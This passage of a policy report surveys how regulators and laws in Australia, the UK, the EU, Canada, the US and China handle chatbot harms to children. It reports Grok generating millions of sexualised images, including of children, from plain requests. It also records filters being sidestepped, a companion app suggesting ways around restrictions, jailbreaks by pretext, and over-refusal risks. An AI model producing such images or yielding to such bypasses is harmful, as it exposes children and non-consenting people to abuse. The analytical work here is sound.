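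Chai and Nomi also did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a prompt. Chub AI neither checked prompts for self-harm nor directed users to help. Chub AI and Nomi did not screen prompts and answers on all their relevant models, and Chai did not screen answers on all of its relevant models. Chub AI responded to some Australian searches for restricted characters by suggesting a way round the restriction.

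Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child sexual abuse material, which eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when it detected new abuse material of this kind in the chatbot's answers, but not when it detected requests for such material. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, 16 of them moderators. Chai reported 6.5 safety staff, and Nomi had seven employees in total.

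eSafety asked for the error rate of each filtering tool. Despite its legal powers, it could not find out how often the filters failed, in some cases because the company itself did not know. Chub AI had no error rates, and Nomi said it had stopped recording them. Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, but that its methods did not produce a single error rate.

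The findings are also limited because they rely on what the companies reported. eSafety did not assess how well the companies' tools worked, and all four services have changed since. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australians in early 2026 and removed its chat feature for under-18s. Chai stopped offering free chats in Australia, although charging for access is not an age check. Nomi promised further age checks and improved its detection of abuse and self-harm material.

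Chub AI withdrew from Australia. eSafety lists this among the changes since the notices, but its full findings date the withdrawal to 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent the notices. The company may have been responding to earlier contact with the regulator. Character.AI's change also has several possible causes, since the company had announced in October 2025, while facing lawsuits in the United States, that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

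An earlier round of notices produced some figures on Gemini, which, unlike these four services, is a general-purpose chatbot. In March 2024, eSafety questioned Google and five other services about terrorist material and related harms. Google disclosed that between April 2023 and February 2024 it had received 258 user reports of suspected terrorist or extremist material made with Gemini, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. It did not say how many of the reports proved correct. Like other counts of complaints, these figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

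### Italy's decisions on age checks

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, had objected to missing age checks much earlier. In March 2023, it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because nothing prevented children from receiving unsuitable answers. The order took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI began asking users to confirm their age.

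In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for lacking age verification and partly for its handling of personal data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. In 2025, the Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The Garante found that Luka had no age check when the authority first intervened in February 2023, and that the system Luka added later was still deficient.

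These cases concern data protection, so the Garante could find a violation based on the lack of an effective age check, without measuring how often children received harmful answers. That makes such cases easier to prove, but they provide little evidence of how well the content filters worked.

### How Grok came to produce sexualised images

Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it questions in public. In late December 2025, X began letting users have Grok alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

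Interest grew rapidly on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexualised. In a New York Times analysis, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, probably showed women in a sexualised way.

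The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had also tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results of its AI-assisted count. The Center classed 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised and scaled this up to about 4.6 million images:

(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

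The same calculation for the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample gives about 23,300.

The two totals differ largely because the Center included men and children and covered two more days. According to Newswav, the Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, which is close to the newspaper's 1.8 million even though the two teams used different methods.

The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images. For a count that small, chance alone gives a margin of about

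1.96 / √101 ≈ 20%,

or a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging a person's age would widen it further.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more to the three million estimate than sampling error does. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish whether the people shown had consented. Some of the images may have been pictures users requested of themselves.

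For the same reason, the Center's figure of 23,300 is not a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the Center did not apply a legal test, and its figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum. Still, the episode was not minor. Even if only a tenth of the Center's total showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

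### Missing filters and defeated ones

xAI's explanation that "adversarial hacking" was partly to blame, mentioned earlier, fits the evidence poorly. Users typed short, plain requests in public and Grok carried them out. People who had never tried to defeat a filter could copy the request above theirs. Most of the known cases are therefore default failures. Nobody outside the company can give an exact share, because neither estimate sorted the images by the prompts behind them.

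Company policy also seems to partly explain the missing protection. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its video generator months earlier. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users a month. Lawsuits allege that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards and trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

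Bypassing became relevant only after X added filters. On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, it said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A user who asked for a leotard instead of a bikini was bypassing a filter, though a narrow one that blocked particular words or items better than it prevented the harm.

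The restrictions also did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. A user who moves there from X is choosing a version of the product without the filter, which is not a jailbreak.

Blocking new images did not remove existing ones. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts containing them. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

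The dispute over who is responsible has since reached the courts. In July, xAI took a user from South Carolina to court, alleging that he had made child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In other cases, plaintiffs suing xAI argue that the company is responsible for what Grok makes. Also in July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

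### Governments' first responses

Governments reacted within days. Fortune (2026) reports that by 6 January Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action from X, the European Commission had denounced Grok, and officials in France, India and Malaysia had also responded. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) records that some bans ended after xAI introduced safety measures. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that California and the UK Information Commissioner's Office also opened inquiries.

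The blocks were fast and did not require a finding about how Grok's filters worked. But they cut off every user of the chatbot, including those who had never made an image. X announced its main restrictions while several governments were acting, so it is impossible to say which government's action had the most effect.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. It aimed to find out whether X had assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had protected users from both. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom welcomed them but kept the case open.

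On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its investigation could cover Grok on X but not the standalone Grok service in the same way. The UK government acknowledged this gap in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). X's new restrictions in January had also applied mostly to Grok on X, which left the standalone service with weaker filters.

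In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would test X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The audit resembles the persona tests described earlier, except that a regulator can compare what its testers encounter with the company's internal records. Ofcom's public summary of the case includes no results from the audit.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom has stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful but legal material. It made no finding on those duties and may return to them.

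Ofcom had discovered a flaw in X's age gate that, in certain circumstances, let users who had not proved their age see pornography. X fixed the flaw as soon as Ofcom raised it, which was one reason for the change. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation.

A quick repair may help users more than a ruling two years later, but it gives anyone who wants to know how well age gates work much less information. Ofcom has not said how many accounts the flaw affected or how long it lasted, and without a finding it may never have to.

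Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the step at which it would set out its evidence and X could reply. It said it was still gathering evidence and aimed to give another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

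The October update also covered X's handling of illegal hate and terrorist posts. X made public commitments on this in May and has now sent its first quarterly report. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports Ofcom's view that X is reviewing reported posts faster but that doubts remain about how effectively it removes illegal ones. This part of the update concerns what people post, so it is not evidence about Grok's filters.

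### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but this was its reason for investigating, not a provisional finding. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate measures at that point.

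The Act also required X to send the Commission a special risk assessment before launching a feature that would have a critical effect on its risks. Investigators can check from records whether X wrote and submitted one, so this part of the case is easier to settle than whether a filter was good enough, which requires judgement.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined three of X's public annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok or mentioned it as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" while describing the area as highly adversarial. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

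X could reply that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, and the Commission has not yet ruled on this. Its ruling will affect other platforms that build chatbots into their services, because if they can leave a chatbot out of the assessment, they can also leave out its filters.

The case was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. An EU ban on AI systems that digitally undress people had started to apply the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The EU had therefore responded to the problem with a new rule before deciding whether X had broken the existing one.

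### Canada's findings

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened complaints against X and xAI on 15 January 2026 and published his conclusions on 11 June, less than five months later. The findings, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), are final as far as his office is concerned.

Dufresne found that both companies had violated Canada's private-sector privacy law. The commissioner said that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about the harm it could do to people's privacy (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). Privacy law suits this problem well because it let the commissioner ask whether the person in the photograph had agreed to the use of their image, whatever prompt the user had typed.

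He also held that the companies, and not only users, are responsible when they provide a service that collects personal information and turns it into deepfakes. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) reports that he judged the safeguards in place by June still insufficient and recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive ones. The companies disputed the findings and said they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do.

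xAI accepted some of the recommendations, but Dufresne considered the violation to be continuing, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He cannot compel the companies to comply, and IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* notes that he used the case to call for stronger powers. Weak powers may even help to explain the speed. Ofcom must build a case that can support a very large fine and survive a challenge in court, while Dufresne's conclusions were recommendations.

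### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened the broadest inquiry of any regulator so far. On 11 September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The list includes the makers of the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, but not Anthropic.

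The FTC asked the companies how they test for harm before and after release, what they do to reduce harm to children, how they enforce their own age limits, and how they make money from users' attention. The last question is relevant to many of the private lawsuits, which claim that companies kept people talking at the expense of safety. Internal documents could provide evidence for or against this that chat transcripts cannot.

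The FTC issued the orders to study the industry, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which does not require it to suspect any company of breaking the law. It can open enforcement cases later based on what it learns. The companies' answers are largely confidential, and the public normally sees only a summary that combines or removes commercial details.

Such studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, and by then companies would have replaced every model it described several times. The report's findings on business incentives and testing practices might stay relevant longer than any figures on filters.

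The FTC's orders may have influenced companies before the agency issued any report. OpenAI introduced parental controls later in September 2025, and Character.AI announced its restrictions on under-18s the following month. But the Raine family had sued OpenAI in August, and Character.AI was also facing claims from families, so the timing alone cannot show how much the orders contributed to these changes.

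### State suits against OpenAI

State governments have gone further than the FTC by suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, in the week of lawsuits Bernard and Hendrix described. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

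OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet tested either side's statements.

Much of the alleged conduct overlaps with the families' suits, but the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in one death, whereas a claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its product and what it knew at the time. Internal test results could therefore be decisive. If they showed frequent failures in long conversations while OpenAI was telling parents that ChatGPT was safe, that would help the states even if no death could be traced to a particular answer.

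A company can call its product safe while admitting that a determined expert might bypass its filters with a jailbreak, but the claim is much harder to defend if children received harmful answers to plain questions. OpenAI's strongest evidence would be its own records of how often that happened.

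## Laws and codes written for chatbots

Most of the regulators' cases described so far rest on laws about personal data, consumer protection or online platforms. Governments have since begun to write rules specifically for chatbots. These rules differ in which chatbots they cover, what content they restrict, whether companies must check users' ages, and who can punish a breach. They also differ on whether a filter must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass it or only block plain requests for restricted content. Few address this directly, although it could determine whether a company has broken the law when a jailbreak succeeds.

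### Australia's risk tiers

Australia has nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, meant to keep children away from harmful but mostly lawful material. Industry associations drafted them and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable. The last six took effect on 9 March 2026. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the most important of the nine for chatbots, restricts five kinds of AI-generated material: pornography, other high-impact sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, and instructions for violence. Separate standards cover child sexual abuse and terrorist material, which are illegal for users of any age.

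A chatbot falls into the code's "high impact" category if it can produce any of the five kinds of material, unless its controls make the risk "immaterial". The company must then judge how likely Australian children are to generate each kind.

| Risk | Tier | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 | Check ages before giving access to the service or the material, and test the checks over time |
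| Moderate | 2 | Either check ages as in Tier 1, or prevent the material, test the model regularly and fix what the tests find |
| Low | 3 | Neither of these |

One chatbot can be in Tier 1 for pornography and Tier 3 for violence. A service built mainly to produce one restricted kind of material is automatically placed in Tier 1 for that kind.

General-purpose chatbots can avoid age checks by having good filters. De Silva's *Crackdown on 'lawful but awful' content to protect kids*, published before the codes began, reported that lower-risk services such as ChatGPT and Copilot would need safeguards against sexualised conversations and encouragement of self-harm, but not age verification. This gives companies a reason to improve their filters, since age checks cost money and drive some users away. The approach also relies heavily on each company's assessment of its own product.

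How well the filters must work is less clear. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) treats a risk as immaterial only if the restricted material is very unlikely to appear, because the consequences are almost always significant. eSafety recommends controls on training data, prompts and answers. It also acknowledges that general-purpose services usually carry some risk of people circumventing their safeguards, even if they prohibit such material.

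On a strict reading, few chatbots would qualify. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT's app gave harmful content in 23 of 60 attacks. But the audit used a persistent automated attacker and a different list of harms. A company could instead measure the risk among ordinary teenagers and get a much lower figure. Both approaches are defensible because the guidance sets neither a numerical limit nor a standard test.

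The Tier 2 duties deal with bypassing more directly. A company that chooses prevention over age checks must adjust its models to reduce both "misuse and unintentional use", which covers jailbreaks as well as failures in ordinary use, but it does not have to stop every jailbreak. eSafety concentrates on systemic failures, so a single harmful answer is unlikely to lead to a penalty. The case for a penalty would be much stronger if a company left a widely shared jailbreak working for months.

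The code puts lighter duties on companies that supply models for enterprise customers' own products. Their services fall into Tier 3 without a risk assessment, so the main duties apply to whoever runs the finished chatbot. That company may have little control over the model it rents, but it is still expected to use whatever other safeguards it can. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) uses similar risk tiers for companion features inside social networks.

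Where the codes require age checks, companies can choose the method. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the method must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and a companion chatbot may apply it at login or when a user requests restricted material.

The maximum penalty for a company comes from multiplying the limit for an individual by five:

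30,000 penalty units × A$330 × 5 = A$49.5 million

eSafety can direct a company that breaches a code to comply, and a court can impose a penalty only if the company disobeys. Under the standards on child abuse and terrorist material, eSafety can go to court without first giving such a direction.

eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material among the regulator's first priorities for 2026. Evidence of how well the code works will take longer. eSafety can ask companies to report on their compliance, but the first reports are not due until at least a year after the code began, in March 2027.

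### The gap in British law

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers services where users share content and services that search the web. It also covers services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, and requires those services to have highly effective age checks. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributes Ofcom's decision not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app to these definitions.

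Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends little on how dangerous the chatbot is. Two chatbots could run the same model and give a suicidal user the same answer, but the Act would cover only the one with web search. In *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and two other departments attributed this gap to "certain technicalities" of how services operate.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to close this gap by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations. They can do so to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist certain serious offences. The second purpose is broad enough to cover a fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot, even if the text it writes is not itself illegal. The power took effect at Royal Assent on 29 April, but it imposes no duties on chatbots until ministers make regulations and Parliament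 approves them.

On 8 December, the government began consulting on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers want views only on how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services regulated by Ofcom. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act for a user. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow that year. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as X does now.

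Critics object to how much the power leaves to ministers. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported concern about regulating chatbots through such wide-ranging powers, which let ministers amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act. The memorandum responds that the technology keeps evolving, and that the evidence needed to write detailed duties into the statute will not be available until the government has finished consulting and gathering it. It adds that ministers can use the power only for the two stated purposes, and that Parliament must approve each set of regulations. Parliamentary approval is a real check, but Parliament normally has to accept or reject regulations as a whole.

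A bigger limitation for children is that the power covers only illegal content and criminal use. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the new duties could apply to a chatbot that does it, but much advice that promotes disordered eating is lawful. The Online Safety Act already requires social networks and search services to protect children from such material, but the new power would not extend that duty to standalone chatbots.

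The government plans to protect children partly through another law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. The June progress statement, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), commits the government to keeping under-18s off chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content. On other chatbots, companies could not offer children features that enable sexually explicit role-play, and they would need effective age checks. According to CMS (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, described the first ban as also covering romantic role-play.

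The statement's foreword refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". This wording fits a companion app's adult mode better than a general-purpose chatbot whose filter a teenager has bypassed with prompts. Unless the regulations go further, they will restrict what companies offer children but won't specify how well filters must resist jailbreaks.

In its fuller response in July, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government promised more action on chatbots and on circumvention of the new rules. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reports that chatbots will have to introduce breaks for under-18s. The first regulations will cover social media, and the government expects to introduce the rest by July 2027.

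Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* also describes new offences in the Crime and Policing Act aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which apply to companies as well as individuals. The Act also requires coroners in England and Wales to tell Ofcom about most deaths of children aged 5 to 17, so that Ofcom can order online services to preserve the child's data. That duty was not in force at Royal Assent. According to the memorandum, these automatic orders can go only to services regulated by the Online Safety Act. Until that gap is closed, an order could miss a child's conversations with a standalone chatbot, which may be the most important evidence.

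### Canada's bill

Canada's Bill C-34 had its first reading on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Act and an independent Digital Safety Commission, but it imposes no duties unless Parliament passes it. The government had considered leaving chatbots for later legislation, but Steel and colleagues explain that the bill makes consumer chatbots a regulated class with its own duties, rather than applying rules written for social media.

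The bill should be easier to enforce because it focuses on consumer services. A regulator would examine the ChatGPT app that people use, whichever model it was running at the time. Steel and colleagues recommend this approach because companies choose both the model and the filters around it. Testing the model alone could miss either choice.

The bill's seven categories define harm by content, not by how the user obtained it, so they could apply whether or not the user jailbroke the chatbot. They do not settle how hard a filter should be to bypass, which matters for a regulator that wants to use tests like the McGill audit. Some categories, such as inducing a child to self-harm, also depend on age, so companies may need to at least estimate which users are children.

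### Europe's focus on the largest risks

The European Union's AI Act requires more resistance to deliberate misuse than the British or Australian rules, but for a narrower range of harms. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The models behind the leading chatbots are likely to exceed this threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

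A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

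The code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including threats to public mental health and the spread of child sexual abuse material. A risk must be large in scale to count as systemic, so these duties might not cover a chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice, even though they could cover a weapons jailbreak that nobody has used.

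The Act has other provisions that help children, but none imposes a general safety duty on chatbots. It requires companies to make clear that users are talking to a machine. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but such exploitation and harm are difficult to prove when a product simply answers badly. The recent ban on AI systems that digitally undress people protects both children and adults. The Act does not require chatbots to check users' ages. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

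The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### American states and Congress

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". A chatbot qualifies, regardless of how companies market it, if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts products such as customer-service bots. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition because of its memory and conversational style.

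Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions.

SB 243 does not require age checks. A company that doesn't know a user is 14 has fewer duties, which could discourage it from finding out. From January 2027, another California law, AB 1043, will reduce this problem by requiring operating systems to send apps a user's age range. The age still comes from whoever set up the device, so a false birthdate can give apps the wrong range.

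The law also leaves unclear whether a protocol for preventing self-harm content meets its requirements if a user can jailbreak the chatbot with a simple excuse, such as Adam Raine's false claim that his question was for creative work. Private lawsuits may settle this instead of a regulator, because an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will leave out cases where a chatbot should have referred a user but didn't.

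California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept children off companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and other dangers. Newsom thought it could amount to a total ban on children using such products. His concern was reasonable given the test evidence, because almost any chatbot can foreseeably produce harmful content under enough pressure.

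New York's law on AI companions has required protocols for suicidal users since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In 2026, Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws that take effect in January 2027. Both laws require suicide-prevention measures and extra protection for minors, and they allow private lawsuits.

The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would ban AI companions for minors. Companies that knowingly let chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide could face criminal fines of up to $100,000.

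Technology companies and the Trump administration have pressed for a single national policy that would override many state AI laws. They argue that dozens of different rules are costly to follow, especially for small companies. States reply that Congress has been slow to act, and that overriding their laws before it does would leave children with less protection. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

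That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. It also told officials to exempt child-safety laws from their proposal for Congress to override state rules. That exemption would probably protect the parts of SB 243 about minors, but it may not fully protect the law's suicide protocol, which also covers adults.

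### China's measured refusals

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect. Companies that find illegal content must stop it and improve the model. Rules in force since July 2026 cover AI that simulates human personality and emotional interaction, and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical targets for both kinds of filter error, which the other regimes do not. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Much of the first set concerns political content that democratic countries would not ban, so the standard is a poor guide to what filters should block. But a regulator elsewhere could use the same method for self-harm or weapons. Fixed questions work best for measuring how a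 filter handles ordinary use, but they are a weak test of how it handles a user who keeps rewording a request.

### Privacy and age checks

Many people object that age-based protections for children require companies to collect sensitive information about everyone. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor handled for age-related appeals.

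The Australian codes do not require government identity documents or let the government see who has taken an age check. Companies can instead estimate age from a person's face or behaviour. This reduces the number of documents they hold, but estimating age from behaviour also intrudes on privacy, because companies have to analyse how people use a service that many confide in.

Errors in age estimation also mean that some adults still end up uploading documents. Suppose a chatbot has 9 million adult users and 1 million children, and its age estimate wrongly classes 5% of adults as children and 10% of children as adults. It would place 450,000 adults in the teenage version, where they would make up a third of users, and many would upload a document to leave. It would also treat 100,000 children as adults. Unless the company found a more accurate method, it could misclassify fewer adults only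 by missing more children. The case for age checks is therefore strongest for sexual companion apps, which adults can choose not to use, and weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that people need for work.

### Teenagers who need help

Rules against self-harm content might lead a cautious company to block the whole subject, because the penalties mostly apply to harmful answers, not to unhelpful refusals. None of these regimes requires such a block, and California's requires crisis referrals. Children told the British consultation that AI tools had supported them through difficult times, and DSIT lists this among the benefits of being online.

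Regulators could reduce the problem by testing for both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, as the Chinese standard does. A good test involving a teenager who mentions suicide would check whether the chatbot withholds dangerous information, keeps talking, and directs the teenager to help. If the test checked only the first, a chatbot could pass by ending the conversation.

The trade association techUK argues in *Children Online* that new duties should cover only companion services and exclude AI features embedded in other products, because the risks differ. The exclusion makes sense for a tool that summarises spreadsheets, but it is much less convincing for general-purpose chatbots, since Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT and many Australian children use similar products for personal advice.

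### Free speech

American courts have long been wary of laws that restrict what children can read or watch. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age, even though the law also burdens adults.

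These decisions suggest that age checks for sexual chatbots are more likely to survive a court challenge than limits on violent or upsetting conversations. Laws that require a safety protocol may fare better than bans on particular words, because they regulate the product's design. Companies can reply that designing a chatbot largely means deciding what it will say. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, so either argument could succeed.

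### Moving to unfiltered models

Stricter rules could also push users towards services with no filters at all. Let f₀ be the share of risky conversations that produce harmful content before a new rule, f₁ the share afterwards, and f_u the share on an unfiltered service. If a fraction m of those conversations moves there, the total falls only if

m < (f₀ − f₁) / (f_u − f₁).

With hypothetical values of 10%, 4% and 90%, the limit is about 7%. A rule that cut harmful answers by more than half could still make matters worse if one risky conversation in 14 moved elsewhere. The formula assumes that people who move would otherwise have had typical conversations. But they may be the people most determined to get harmful content. If so, many would have bypassed the original filter anyway, and the added harm could be smaller.

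Most people probably won't switch from ChatGPT to an open-weight model, because ChatGPT is familiar and an open-weight model takes effort to set up. MLex reports that British ministers decided against banning or age-gating VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because evidence showed that few children used them to bypass protections. But that evidence comes from existing restrictions, and children may behave differently when a rule affects a chatbot they use every day.

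The law has much less influence over downloaded models. Under Australia's code, websites that distribute models must tell customers to follow Australian content law and must act against those who don't. But the code does not treat material that someone generates on their own computer as part of the distributor's service. Rules for consumer chatbots can protect people who use the default product, including many in crisis, but they can do little to stop a determined adult with a capable computer.

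### The regimes compared

| Regime | Chatbots covered | Content restricted | Age checks | Deliberate bypassing | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia: codes in force since March 2026 | Those able to produce restricted material, unless the risk is immaterial | Sexual, self-harm and violent material for children | Required in Tier 1, optional in Tier 2 | Tier 2 services that rely on filters must reduce misuse | eSafety; up to A$49.5 million after a company disobeys a direction |
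| UK: Online Safety Act | Those that search the web, let users share content or publish pornography | Illegal content and material harmful to children | Required for pornography | No specific jailbreak standard | Ofcom; up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| UK: December 2026 proposal | Chatbots now outside the Act | Illegal content | Planned separately for sexual features | Can cover criminal use; detail undecided | Ofcom; same maximum fines |
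| Canada: Bill C-34 | Consumer chatbots | Seven categories of harm | May be needed for harms to children | Categories don't depend on how users obtain content | Proposed Digital Safety Commission |
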